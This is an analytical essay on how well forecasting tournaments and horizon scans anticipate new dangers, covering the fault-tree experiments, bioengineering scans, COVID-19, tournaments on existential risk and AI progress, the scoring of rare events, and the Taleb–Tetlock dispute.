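Tetlock took the complaint seriously. He told the seminar that some critics compare tournaments to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is best there. Researchers have good ways to measure the accuracy of answers but much less developed ways to measure the quality of questions, and the early tournaments did not explicitly reward people for asking good ones. He also recalled that when he spoke at the International Monetary Fund, people found it very easy to think of small indicators of global economic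 volatility. But they started from a worry that somebody had already named, and thinking of the worry may be much harder than thinking of indicators for it.

Public forecasting platforms draw on a wider range of people, but their questions seem to follow the news. Zou and colleagues expected fewer questions about Ukraine before 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion. They also found that the share of questions in their "Social" category, which includes COVID-19, rose from 12.6% before mid-2021 to 28.2% afterward, and they suggest the pandemic as a possible reason.

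That is weak evidence that questions are asked late, since the earlier period already included more than a year of the pandemic. It can also be sensible to ask more about a danger once it has arrived, when people have urgent decisions to make. Still, if the news prompts most questions, few will be about dangers that have not yet been in the news.

### The fault-tree experiment

People may not notice when a list of questions has large gaps. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of their 1978 study) used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems".

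Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The group that saw the full tree put 39 cases under those three branches together and 8 under "all other problems". Anyone in the second group who noticed the missing branches should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but the group put only 14 there.

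| Branches removed | Cases that belonged under "all other problems" | Cases that participants put there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 47 | 14 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61 | 23 |

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that people judged a fault tree with half the causes missing to be about as complete as the full one. They also say that professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were roughly as insensitive to the gaps as everyone else.

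That may slightly understate how well the mechanics did. They raised "all other problems" by about half as much as they should have, which was better than the laypeople did. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

The errors in the table are measured against the answers of the group that saw the full tree, not against repair records. That group may have given too many cases to some branches just because the tree named them. If so, the others' mistake was smaller than it appears in the table. The difference is so large, though, that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

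Most drivers have heard of ignition faults, so the experiment tests forgetting more than unawareness. Its participants also read a list rather than writing one, so the results apply best to an official who receives forecasts on 50 questions and assumes that those questions cover the subject. An official who receives a scan's final list of 20 issues could make the same mistake.

A scan's main advantage comes earlier, when participants nominate issues. But a forecasting tournament could also start by asking a varied group of experts to propose subjects for questions. Software that writes questions could make it easier to cover many more of their suggestions.

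### What the bioengineering scans caught

If scans catch dangers that forecasting questions miss, some examples should appear among the 40 issues in the 2017 and 2020 bioengineering scans. Several of those issues did become important.

The 2017 scan listed human genome editing as relevant within five years. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. The scan was right about the subject and the timing, but others were already paying attention to the subject. Chinese researchers had published work on editing human embryos in 2015, and scientists held an international summit on the subject that December. By 2017 a forecaster could have written a clear question about whether a child with an edited genome would be born before 2020.

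The same scan listed "platform technologies" for responding to pandemics, meaning methods that developers can quickly adapt to a new disease, and placed them more than ten years away. Only three years later, in December 2020, British and American regulators authorised COVID-19 vaccines based on messenger RNA, one such technology. The scanners picked an important subject, but their estimate of the date was far too late. They had also identified a way to reduce a danger rather than a danger itself.

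The 2020 scan listed the design of proteins to perform chosen functions as an issue expected to matter within five years. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins so that the screening software used by DNA-synthesis companies often failed to flag them. The researchers worked with the companies on a fix before publishing. Of the three examples, this one best supports horizon scanning, because a broad issue on the list led to a specific security problem within the expected period.

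These cases are among the issues that are easiest to match to later events, so they do not show how often the scanners were right. They also do not show that forecasters had overlooked the same subjects. To establish that, someone would have to check which forecasting questions were open at the time.

### COVID-19 as a test case

Many people had warned of a pandemic like COVID-19. In 2018 the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases included SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, and "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease nobody had identified. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners ran an exercise about a fictional pandemic caused by a new coronavirus.

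Taleb uses the term "black swan" for an extreme event that people fail to foresee. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers place COVID-19 closer to the white end of a scale from black to white swans. Although the virus was new, they note that microbiology textbooks had warned of this kind of catastrophe 20 years earlier.

The bioengineering scanners had an unusually good opportunity to mention the danger of a pandemic, because they met in Cambridge on 9 October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan recognised the first COVID-19 cases. But they were looking for novel issues in bioengineering, and the general danger of a pandemic would have scored badly on novelty because so many people already knew about it. A scan that rewards novelty can therefore leave out a familiar danger, even an imminent one.

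Forecasters had also answered scored questions about infectious disease before December 2019. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers estimated how many more countries would report Ebola cases within eight months. During 2019, the Johns Hopkins centre ran a forecasting platform on which several hundred people predicted the course of outbreaks. These projects mostly dealt with diseases that doctors already knew.

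Tournament organizers could have written a reasonably precise question about an unknown disease, such as "Will a newly identified virus kill more than a million people before the end of 2021?", and used health agencies' published estimates of deaths to settle it. If a tournament left out such a question, the 10% to 90% range might explain why, but vagueness would not.

Influenza pandemics killed roughly a million people or more in 1918, 1957 and 1968. Three such events in a century suggest a chance of about 3% a year, which is too low for the range. Over four years the chance would be

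1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5%,

which is just high enough. A tournament that wanted answers within a year would have excluded a question that a slower tournament could have used.

None of the warnings led to enough preparation. Part of the problem in Britain was that the country had prepared for an influenza pandemic and not for the one that came, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024. A risk list that correctly includes pandemics can therefore still lead a government to plan for the wrong disease.

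Tetlock and colleagues argue that governments cannot afford to plan thoroughly for every threat that somebody names, so they must set priorities, which depend partly on probabilities even when nobody states them. They ask what a sensible American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had measured records of accuracy.

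These questions are reasonable, but they are not evidence that a forecast would have changed the outcome. Suppose a pandemic would cost a country $10 trillion. Even a 1% annual chance means an expected loss of $100 billion a year. If preparation could prevent a tenth of the damage, spending up to $10 billion a year on it would be worthwhile without any special warning. The lack of a higher probability estimate therefore cannot fully explain why governments did so little.

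A well-founded jump to 10% might have helped more with emergency measures, such as buying masks and developing tests a few weeks sooner. Tetlock and colleagues say many warning signals grew stronger that autumn but do not name the signals, so it is hard to judge whether any forecaster could have justified such a jump before December.

### What a fair comparison would need

The IARPA tournaments and the bioengineering scans cannot show which method finds more new dangers. They covered different fields in different years, and neither compared forecasters with scanners. A fair comparison would require both groups to cover the same field, start on the same date, and put their full output on record before anyone knew the outcomes.

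Researchers could do a rough version with existing material by taking the 20 issues from the 2017 scan and searching the archives of public forecasting platforms for questions that were already open when the scan appeared. The dataset from Zou and colleagues would make this easier because it records when each question opened. The researchers would also need to look for dangers that had a forecasting question but were missing from the scan. Otherwise they could find only the gaps that favour scanning. Some researchers have begun to measure gaps in sets of questions about AI.

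A better test would start now, with experts randomly assigned to two groups that have equal time and money. One group would run a horizon scan to identify 20 issues, and the other would write 20 forecasting questions. Ten years later, a panel that had seen neither list would name the ten most harmful developments in the field, and other judges would count how many each group had covered.

The judges would need a strict rule for what counts as covered. An entry on "misuse of biotechnology" would match almost any biological attack, while a question about one government's statement might match none, even if the people who wrote it had foreseen the attack in detail. One fair rule would require each group to write down at the start how it expected the harm to come about, and would count a match only if events roughly followed that course.

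## How accurate forecasts of new and rare events have been

Crowds of forecasters have a good record on ordinary questions. Researchers checked about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, so events given a 10% chance happened roughly 10% of the time. However, the study found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. If only a small share of the questions concern new technological dangers, forecasts of those dangers could be badly wrong without much effect on the average.

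### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

More direct evidence comes from a tournament about threats to humanity's survival. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the four stages of deliberation that participants went through. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

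The organisers wanted to know, among other things, whether accurate short-term forecasters hold different views about the distant future from inaccurate ones. The answer might have helped with a large disagreement over the chance of human extinction by 2100, which the median superforecaster put at 1% and the median expert at 6%. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, but 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025.

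The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* highlights four AI results that both groups of forecasters had thought unlikely. Three were scores on benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

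| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

No AI had come near an Olympiad gold medal in 2022, so that question is the closest of the four to a forecast of an unprecedented event. One such surprise does not refute a forecast of 2.3%, but four are harder to attribute to chance. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The results were not independent, because better language models raised all four. The forecasters seem to have made one large mistake about the speed of AI progress, which affected all four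 forecasts.

Superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Predicting faster progress in climate technology because AI had advanced sooner than expected would have made these errors larger.

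The experts were more accurate on AI and the superforecasters on climate technology, which may help explain why their overall accuracy was nearly identical. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

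Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts "no change" will score well in most periods for the same reason. But it will never predict a new danger, so a high score is not a good reason to rely on it.

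The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant. The tournament therefore gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 1% to the experts' 6%, or the reverse.

Forecasting skill may still matter for long-term risk. The 38 questions measure skill only roughly, partly because several had linked outcomes, and a rough measure pulls any correlation towards zero. Predicting the next three years and predicting the next 80 may also be mostly different skills. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

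### Later forecasts of AI progress

The Institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys, which collect numerical forecasts about AI's future from computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the surveys repeat topics, researchers can see how people's forecasts change and how wrong they were.

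So far the panel has also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by panel members, AI researchers and company leaders, including those Todd made after joining the panel in August 2025. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

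The table below combines some of Todd's figures with results from an April and May 2026 panel survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The time horizon, measured by the evaluation group METR, is the number of hours a human expert needs for software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

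| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours (medians of the three groups) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

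The time horizon forecast was out of date before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, so the panel was predicting that it would roughly double in eight months. METR published the new figure on 8 May.

Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million reward each, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that its median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. That summer, top forecasters had given a 5% chance of this happening within the year (Alexander 2026,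 *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

Todd attributes the low forecasts to AI having improved faster since 2024 and to the difficulty of telling, in early 2025, whether the faster trend would last. Todd therefore often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. This compromise was understandable but likely to be wrong whichever trend continued. A forecaster in this position would do better to report two clusters of probability, one around each trend, than a single number in the middle.

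Todd also wrongly expected benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points. Low scores tend to grow by a steady multiple instead. On that view, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds two points to 10% and predicts 12% will guess far too low.

Respondents to a separate survey did better. They predicted AI benchmark results about a year ahead, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores their answers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were fairly close on two other benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The same respondents underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress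 in 2026*.

The survey's respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd, one of the panel's optimists, expected by the end of 2026. People who volunteer for a survey about AI benchmarks probably follow the field closely, and that may have mattered more than a track record on geopolitical questions. Todd did not underestimate everything, however. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 looks too high, and he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

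The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a standard set of questions, although the comparison relies on superforecasters' answers from 2024. But Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. Accuracy on elections and economic data does not seem to carry over to a technology that is changing this fast.

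### From AI progress to AI harm

Forecasts of benchmark scores and of catastrophes are connected, although a forecaster could underestimate scores on FrontierMath and still be right about the chance of a catastrophe. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answer for the period to 2030 as 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly.

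Suppose those were the only two possibilities. An expert who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would have an overall estimate of

0.9 × 0.08% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.17%.

If the expert had underestimated AI progress and the right probability for rapid progress was 40%, their risk estimate would rise to about 0.45%, even if their view of how dangerous each kind of progress is stayed the same. So someone who learns they have underestimated AI progress should usually raise their estimate of AI risk too.

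The panel's forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to score. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because the models had already been released, so a forecaster who had foreseen that governments would soon start to restrict AI models would not yet have received credit for it.

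The panel itself will decide the answers to other questions, similar to the expert panels that Prelec proposed. For example, AGI will count as having arrived if more than half of the panel agrees that it has. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, expects it in 2050. Such questions are easy to misread. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that the report had misstated the answers to one question about what the panel would later conclude, and the Institute corrected it.

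The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's tenth survey, in which members forecast the benefits of AI. They thought that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. No one will be able to score that forecast, or the ones about catastrophe, for a long time.

### Why rare events defeat ordinary scoring

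Waiting is only part of the difficulty with rare events. Suppose the true chance of a certain accident is 0.1%. One forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1%. The second is wrong by a factor of ten, but under the Brier score the expected cost of the error is only

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

A forecaster who says 50.9% when the true chance is 50% pays exactly the same.

For the logarithmic score, with a true chance of *q* and a forecast of *p*, the expected cost is

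q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| True chance | Forecast | Expected Brier cost | Expected logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |

On average, the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 1% when the true probability is 0.1% about 40 times as heavily as a forecast of 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. It penalizes underestimating a danger, by forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, about twice as heavily as the reverse error, while the Brier score penalizes the two equally. Neither score accounts for how much harm the event would do, which is central to Taleb's criticism of tournaments.

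The choice of scoring rule can decide which forecaster does better. Suppose the two forecasters answer 200 separate questions, one always saying 0.1% and the other always saying 1%, and one accident happens. The forecaster who said 0.1% has a slightly lower, and so better, total Brier score (0.998 against 1.000), but the one who said 1% has a lower total logarithmic penalty (6.6 against 7.1).

The logarithmic score is the better measure here. The probability of exactly one accident in 200 questions is 16% if the chance is 0.1% each time, and 27% if it is 1%. The evidence therefore slightly favours 1%, and the logarithmic score always ranks forecasters by how probable their forecasts made the actual results.

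But the logarithmic score cannot supply evidence that does not exist. Most of the time nothing happens, and each time nothing happens the evidence shifts towards the forecaster who said 0.1% by a factor of only

0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an accident at 0.1% for each question and another puts it at 1%. It takes about 331 questions without an accident to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster, a reasonable standard for telling the two apart. Even if 0.1% is correct, there is a 28% chance of at least one accident in 331 questions. One accident shifts the odds tenfold towards the second forecaster, and it takes another 254 questions without an accident to make up for it.

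An organiser who asked one question a year about one kind of accident would need more than three centuries to ask 331 questions. The organiser could instead ask about 331 different dangers in one year. The results would show whether a forecaster's small probabilities tend to be too high or too low overall, but not whether they are right for any particular danger. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, but a single war could cause several of them.

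Scoring forecasts of a global catastrophe will probably teach us little, even when forecasters disagree widely. In an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, which brought together people with opposing views, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If no such catastrophe happens by 2100, that will favour the sceptics by odds of only about 1.25 to 1.

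Small differences in skill are hard to detect even on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals did better by 0.26 points per question, but results varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. AI programs can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which will make such comparisons more precise. This will help with rare accidents only to the extent that people can think of enough separate questions to ask.

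### Have forecasts improved decisions?

People can also judge forecasting by whether it leads to better decisions. In 2026 this question led to a funding dispute within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and whose donors pay for much of the research on forecasting. The dispute began when a critic argued that donors should stop funding forecasting. The critic had spent about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market (a site where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities).

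The critic estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Other causes have results to show, such as hens no longer kept in cages and malaria deaths prevented, but the critic could find no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision on something that mattered. Most of the money had gone to platforms and tools. The critic reasoned that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mainly be paying good forecasters to answer important questions. The critic suspected that forecasting survives because it is an enjoyable game that feels like useful work.

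The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive agreed with some of this, saying that typical experts and superforecasters had been disappointingly inaccurate about AI progress and that forecasting research still had far less influence than the chief executive had hoped. But the chief executive said that much of that influence was confidential, and that the Institute had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and advised senior US national security officials. The chief executive also thought it fairer to compare the Institute with think tanks, whose effects are just as hard to trace, than with charities that distribute malaria nets.

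One of the chief executive's public examples involved the Persuasion Tournament. Its participants had predicted that AI models would soon get close to the maximum score on most existing benchmarks, and the tournament showed that people's disagreements about AI's impact were not about progress on those benchmarks. Partly because of this, a large funder offered grants for better benchmarks. The decision looks sensible, but the same forecasters gave low probabilities to the scores that AI reached by 2025. The funder needed to know only roughly where benchmark scores were heading, so the example is better evidence for asking people for forecasts than for paying for precise probabilities.

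The confidential examples are harder to assess because outsiders cannot check them and because forecasts can influence decisions without improving them. One participant in the debate argued that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may have made AI companies' policies worse. That is speculation too, but if a company relaxed its safeguards because a forecast was too low, that would also count as influence.

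A researcher who helps run a yearly survey of AI forecasts defended it as a way to measure how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected, and to find out who predicts it best, rather than as a direct guide to important decisions. The survey is cheap to run, and the results so far suggest that it can at least measure progress against expectations. It is less clear that it can identify the best forecasters, because a few questions a year, many of them about the same trend, may reward people who happened to be optimistic.

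Another participant in the debate, who works on predicting the results of social science research, knew of no randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions and was working on one. Such a trial might give forecasts to some grant-makers but not others, then compare how their grants turned out. It would suit frequent decisions whose results appear within a year or two. A trial of precautions against a one-in-a-thousand accident would need a very large number of decisions before the two groups had enough accidents to compare.

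## Whether a horizon scan can be scored

Horizon scans are usually even harder to score than forecasts of rare dangers. Most entries have no probability, many have no closing date, and the wording is loose enough to fit several outcomes.

The 2020 bioengineering scan included an entry on cloud laboratories, which the organisers expected to matter most within five years, but no outcome by 2025 would clearly have counted against the panel. If somebody had used a cloud lab to make a toxin, the panel could have counted the entry as a success. It could also have counted new rules on checking customers, because the entry mentions a lack of guidance. If neither had happened, the panel could have said that the issue was still emerging or that its warning had worked.

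Leaving out the probability also hides disagreement. One panel might give an issue a 5% chance of causing serious harm and another might give it 60%, yet both could publish the same entry. Without these estimates, neither the panels nor their readers can use later events to judge how skilled each panel is.

### Experts who rarely learn how accurate they are

Experts' judgements might be accurate even if nobody checks them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested this with 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials, who were attending military colleges, each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. For example, they judged whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

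Statements the officials considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When the officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have had better Brier scores if they had assigned 50% to every statement.

Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, but this did not help. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. A scan panel that avoids probabilities may be just as overconfident, but nobody will be able to measure it.

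The officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they were shown. Half of one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. A panel that considers candidate dangers one at a time may make the same mistake.

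Friedman thinks the officials were overconfident partly because they seldom get explicit feedback on their judgements. A random subset spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been, and this helped. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, but this was still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

These were quick answers, mostly about current facts, so a panel that spends months on a scan may do better. The officials were even more overconfident on the small number of questions about the future, though those questions may have been harder. By contrast, an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit found that its analysts were not confident enough. Scan organisers therefore can't assume they know whether their own panel is overconfident or underconfident.

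The officials' probabilities in the study were badly off, but the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. This is encouraging for scans, because a panel mainly needs to put issues in roughly the right order to produce a useful shortlist. Someone would still have to check whether scan panels can do this for new technologies.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory offers a way to score a horizon scan. A hit is a real danger that the panel flags, a miss is a real danger that it does not flag, and a false alarm is a flagged issue that turns out to be harmless. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that the panel flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless issues that it flags.

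Suppose a panel scores every candidate issue by how worrying it looks and flags those that reach a chosen score, the alarm threshold. Real dangers score higher on average than harmless issues, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A lower threshold flags more real dangers (hits) but also produces more false alarms.

The size of the overlap depends on the panel's skill. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve and the average real danger scores one standard deviation above the average harmless issue. If the panel sets its threshold at the average score of the real dangers, it flags 50% of them and 16% of the harmless issues. If it lowers the threshold to the average score of the harmless issues, it flags 84% of the real dangers but also 50% of the harmless issues.

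Tetlock and colleagues use these figures in a hypothetical curve for superforecasters and add a lower one for ordinary forecasters. The table applies both curves to 1,000 candidate issues, of which 10 are real dangers and 990 are harmless.

| Hit rate | Real dangers flagged, out of 10 | False alarms by superforecasters | False alarms by ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 158 | 307 |
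| 84% | 8.4 | 495 | 663 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 891 | 950 |

Even the superforecasters' shortest list, which catches five of the ten real dangers and misses the other five, has more than 30 false alarms for every real danger. Most of the flagged issues are harmless because harmless issues outnumber real dangers by 99 to 1 at the start. A skilled panel may therefore produce a scan whose entries mostly come to nothing.

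The curves are only illustrations. Tetlock and colleagues based them roughly on tournament questions about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, and a panel looking for unprecedented dangers could be much less accurate.

### When a longer list is worth having

If the superforecasters raise their hit rate from 50% to 84%, they flag another 340 issues, of which 3.4 are real. That is 1%, the same proportion as among the original 1,000, so on average the extra issues are no more likely to be real than issues picked at random.

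The longer list can still be worthwhile if checking an issue is cheap. Suppose an expert can check one for $2,000 and always recognises a real danger. Checking the extra 340 issues would cost $680,000, or $200,000 for each additional danger found. That would be worth paying if early notice of a danger typically saved $10 million. But if each check required a $1 million research project, each additional danger would cost $100 million to find, and the shorter list would be better.

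Real checks make mistakes too, but they can be done in stages. Suppose the panel flags 503 issues at the 84% hit rate and a second group examines them using fresh evidence. If that group has the same hit and false-alarm rates and its errors are independent of the panel's, about 7 real dangers and 248 harmless issues remain. The organisers can then spend more on each remaining issue.

Any threshold implies a probability, even if nobody states one. A check is worth its cost only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. If a check costs $2,000 and the benefit is $200,000, the threshold is 1%, so a panel that drops the issue is acting as if the chance of danger were below 1%. A panel that decides to publish exactly 20 issues also sets a threshold, because it treats the 21st as not worth the space.

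### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Tetlock and colleagues drew their curves to answer a criticism of forecasting tournaments. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argued in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that tournaments are the wrong tool for pandemics and similar dangers. These dangers are "fat-tailed", which means that a few enormous events account for most of the total harm, so the average of past events is a poor guide to what to expect.

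For dangers that can spread and threaten survival, they want people to have "evidence of no harm" before going ahead, instead of waiting for evidence of harm before taking precautions. They say someone unsure of the pilot's skill should get off the plane while they still can. They also warn that when harm is extremely fat-tailed, the usual estimates of an alarm system's hits and false alarms would be misleading.

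Part of their case is mathematical. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, distinguish the probability that harm will exceed some threshold from the amount of harm to expect. Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people. Multiplying the two figures gives 10 expected deaths, but this treats every such disaster as if it killed exactly 1,000. If *X* is the death toll and *K* is the threshold, the expected deaths from disasters above the threshold are

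K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx,

with the integral running from *K* to infinity. The integral adds the deaths beyond the first 1,000. If the chance of exceeding a given toll falls with the cube of the toll, the integral adds 5 deaths, for a total of 15. If the chance falls with the power of 1.1, the integral adds 100, for a total of 110. At a power of 1 or below, the total is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues place pandemics and wars in that range. The size of the world's population limits the real total, but the largest disasters would still dominate it. A forecaster could get the 1% exactly right and have no idea how much harm to expect.

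Tetlock and colleagues reply that the intelligence tournaments were not designed to measure such extremes. They see the two programmes as complementary. Forecasting researchers try to reduce false alarms at any given hit rate, while Taleb wants decision-makers to accept more false alarms to avoid a catastrophic miss. In the table above, better forecasters move from the right-hand column to the one beside it, and more cautious decision-makers move down the rows.

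Taleb and his co-authors reject this proposed reconciliation. They think that the language of false positives suits medicine but not risk and insurance, and that warning people is different from predicting. Taleb and Tetlock even disagree about an article they wrote together. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) separates yes-or-no bets from real-world exposures, whose payoffs vary in size. Tetlock now cites it as a recognition that the approaches are complementary, while Taleb reads it to mean the exact opposite.

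Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may improve forecasts less as events become rarer, and that the standard measures of accuracy become unstable for fat-tailed harms. Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims about risk are "frivolous", and limit their demand for precaution to dangers that can multiply and affect whole systems.

Tetlock and colleagues focus on the word "frivolous", arguing that if nobody may use probabilities to weed out frivolous claims, anyone with a frightening story could veto a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb's limit on which dangers qualify helps only partly, because someone still has to judge whether, say, an engineered microbe could spread outside the laboratory, and could be wrong. Taleb could answer that when the possible loss is ruinous, even a tiny chance of it justifies precaution. But a panel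 that heard 1,000 stories of possible ruin would not have the resources to act on all of them, and some precautions would create new dangers.

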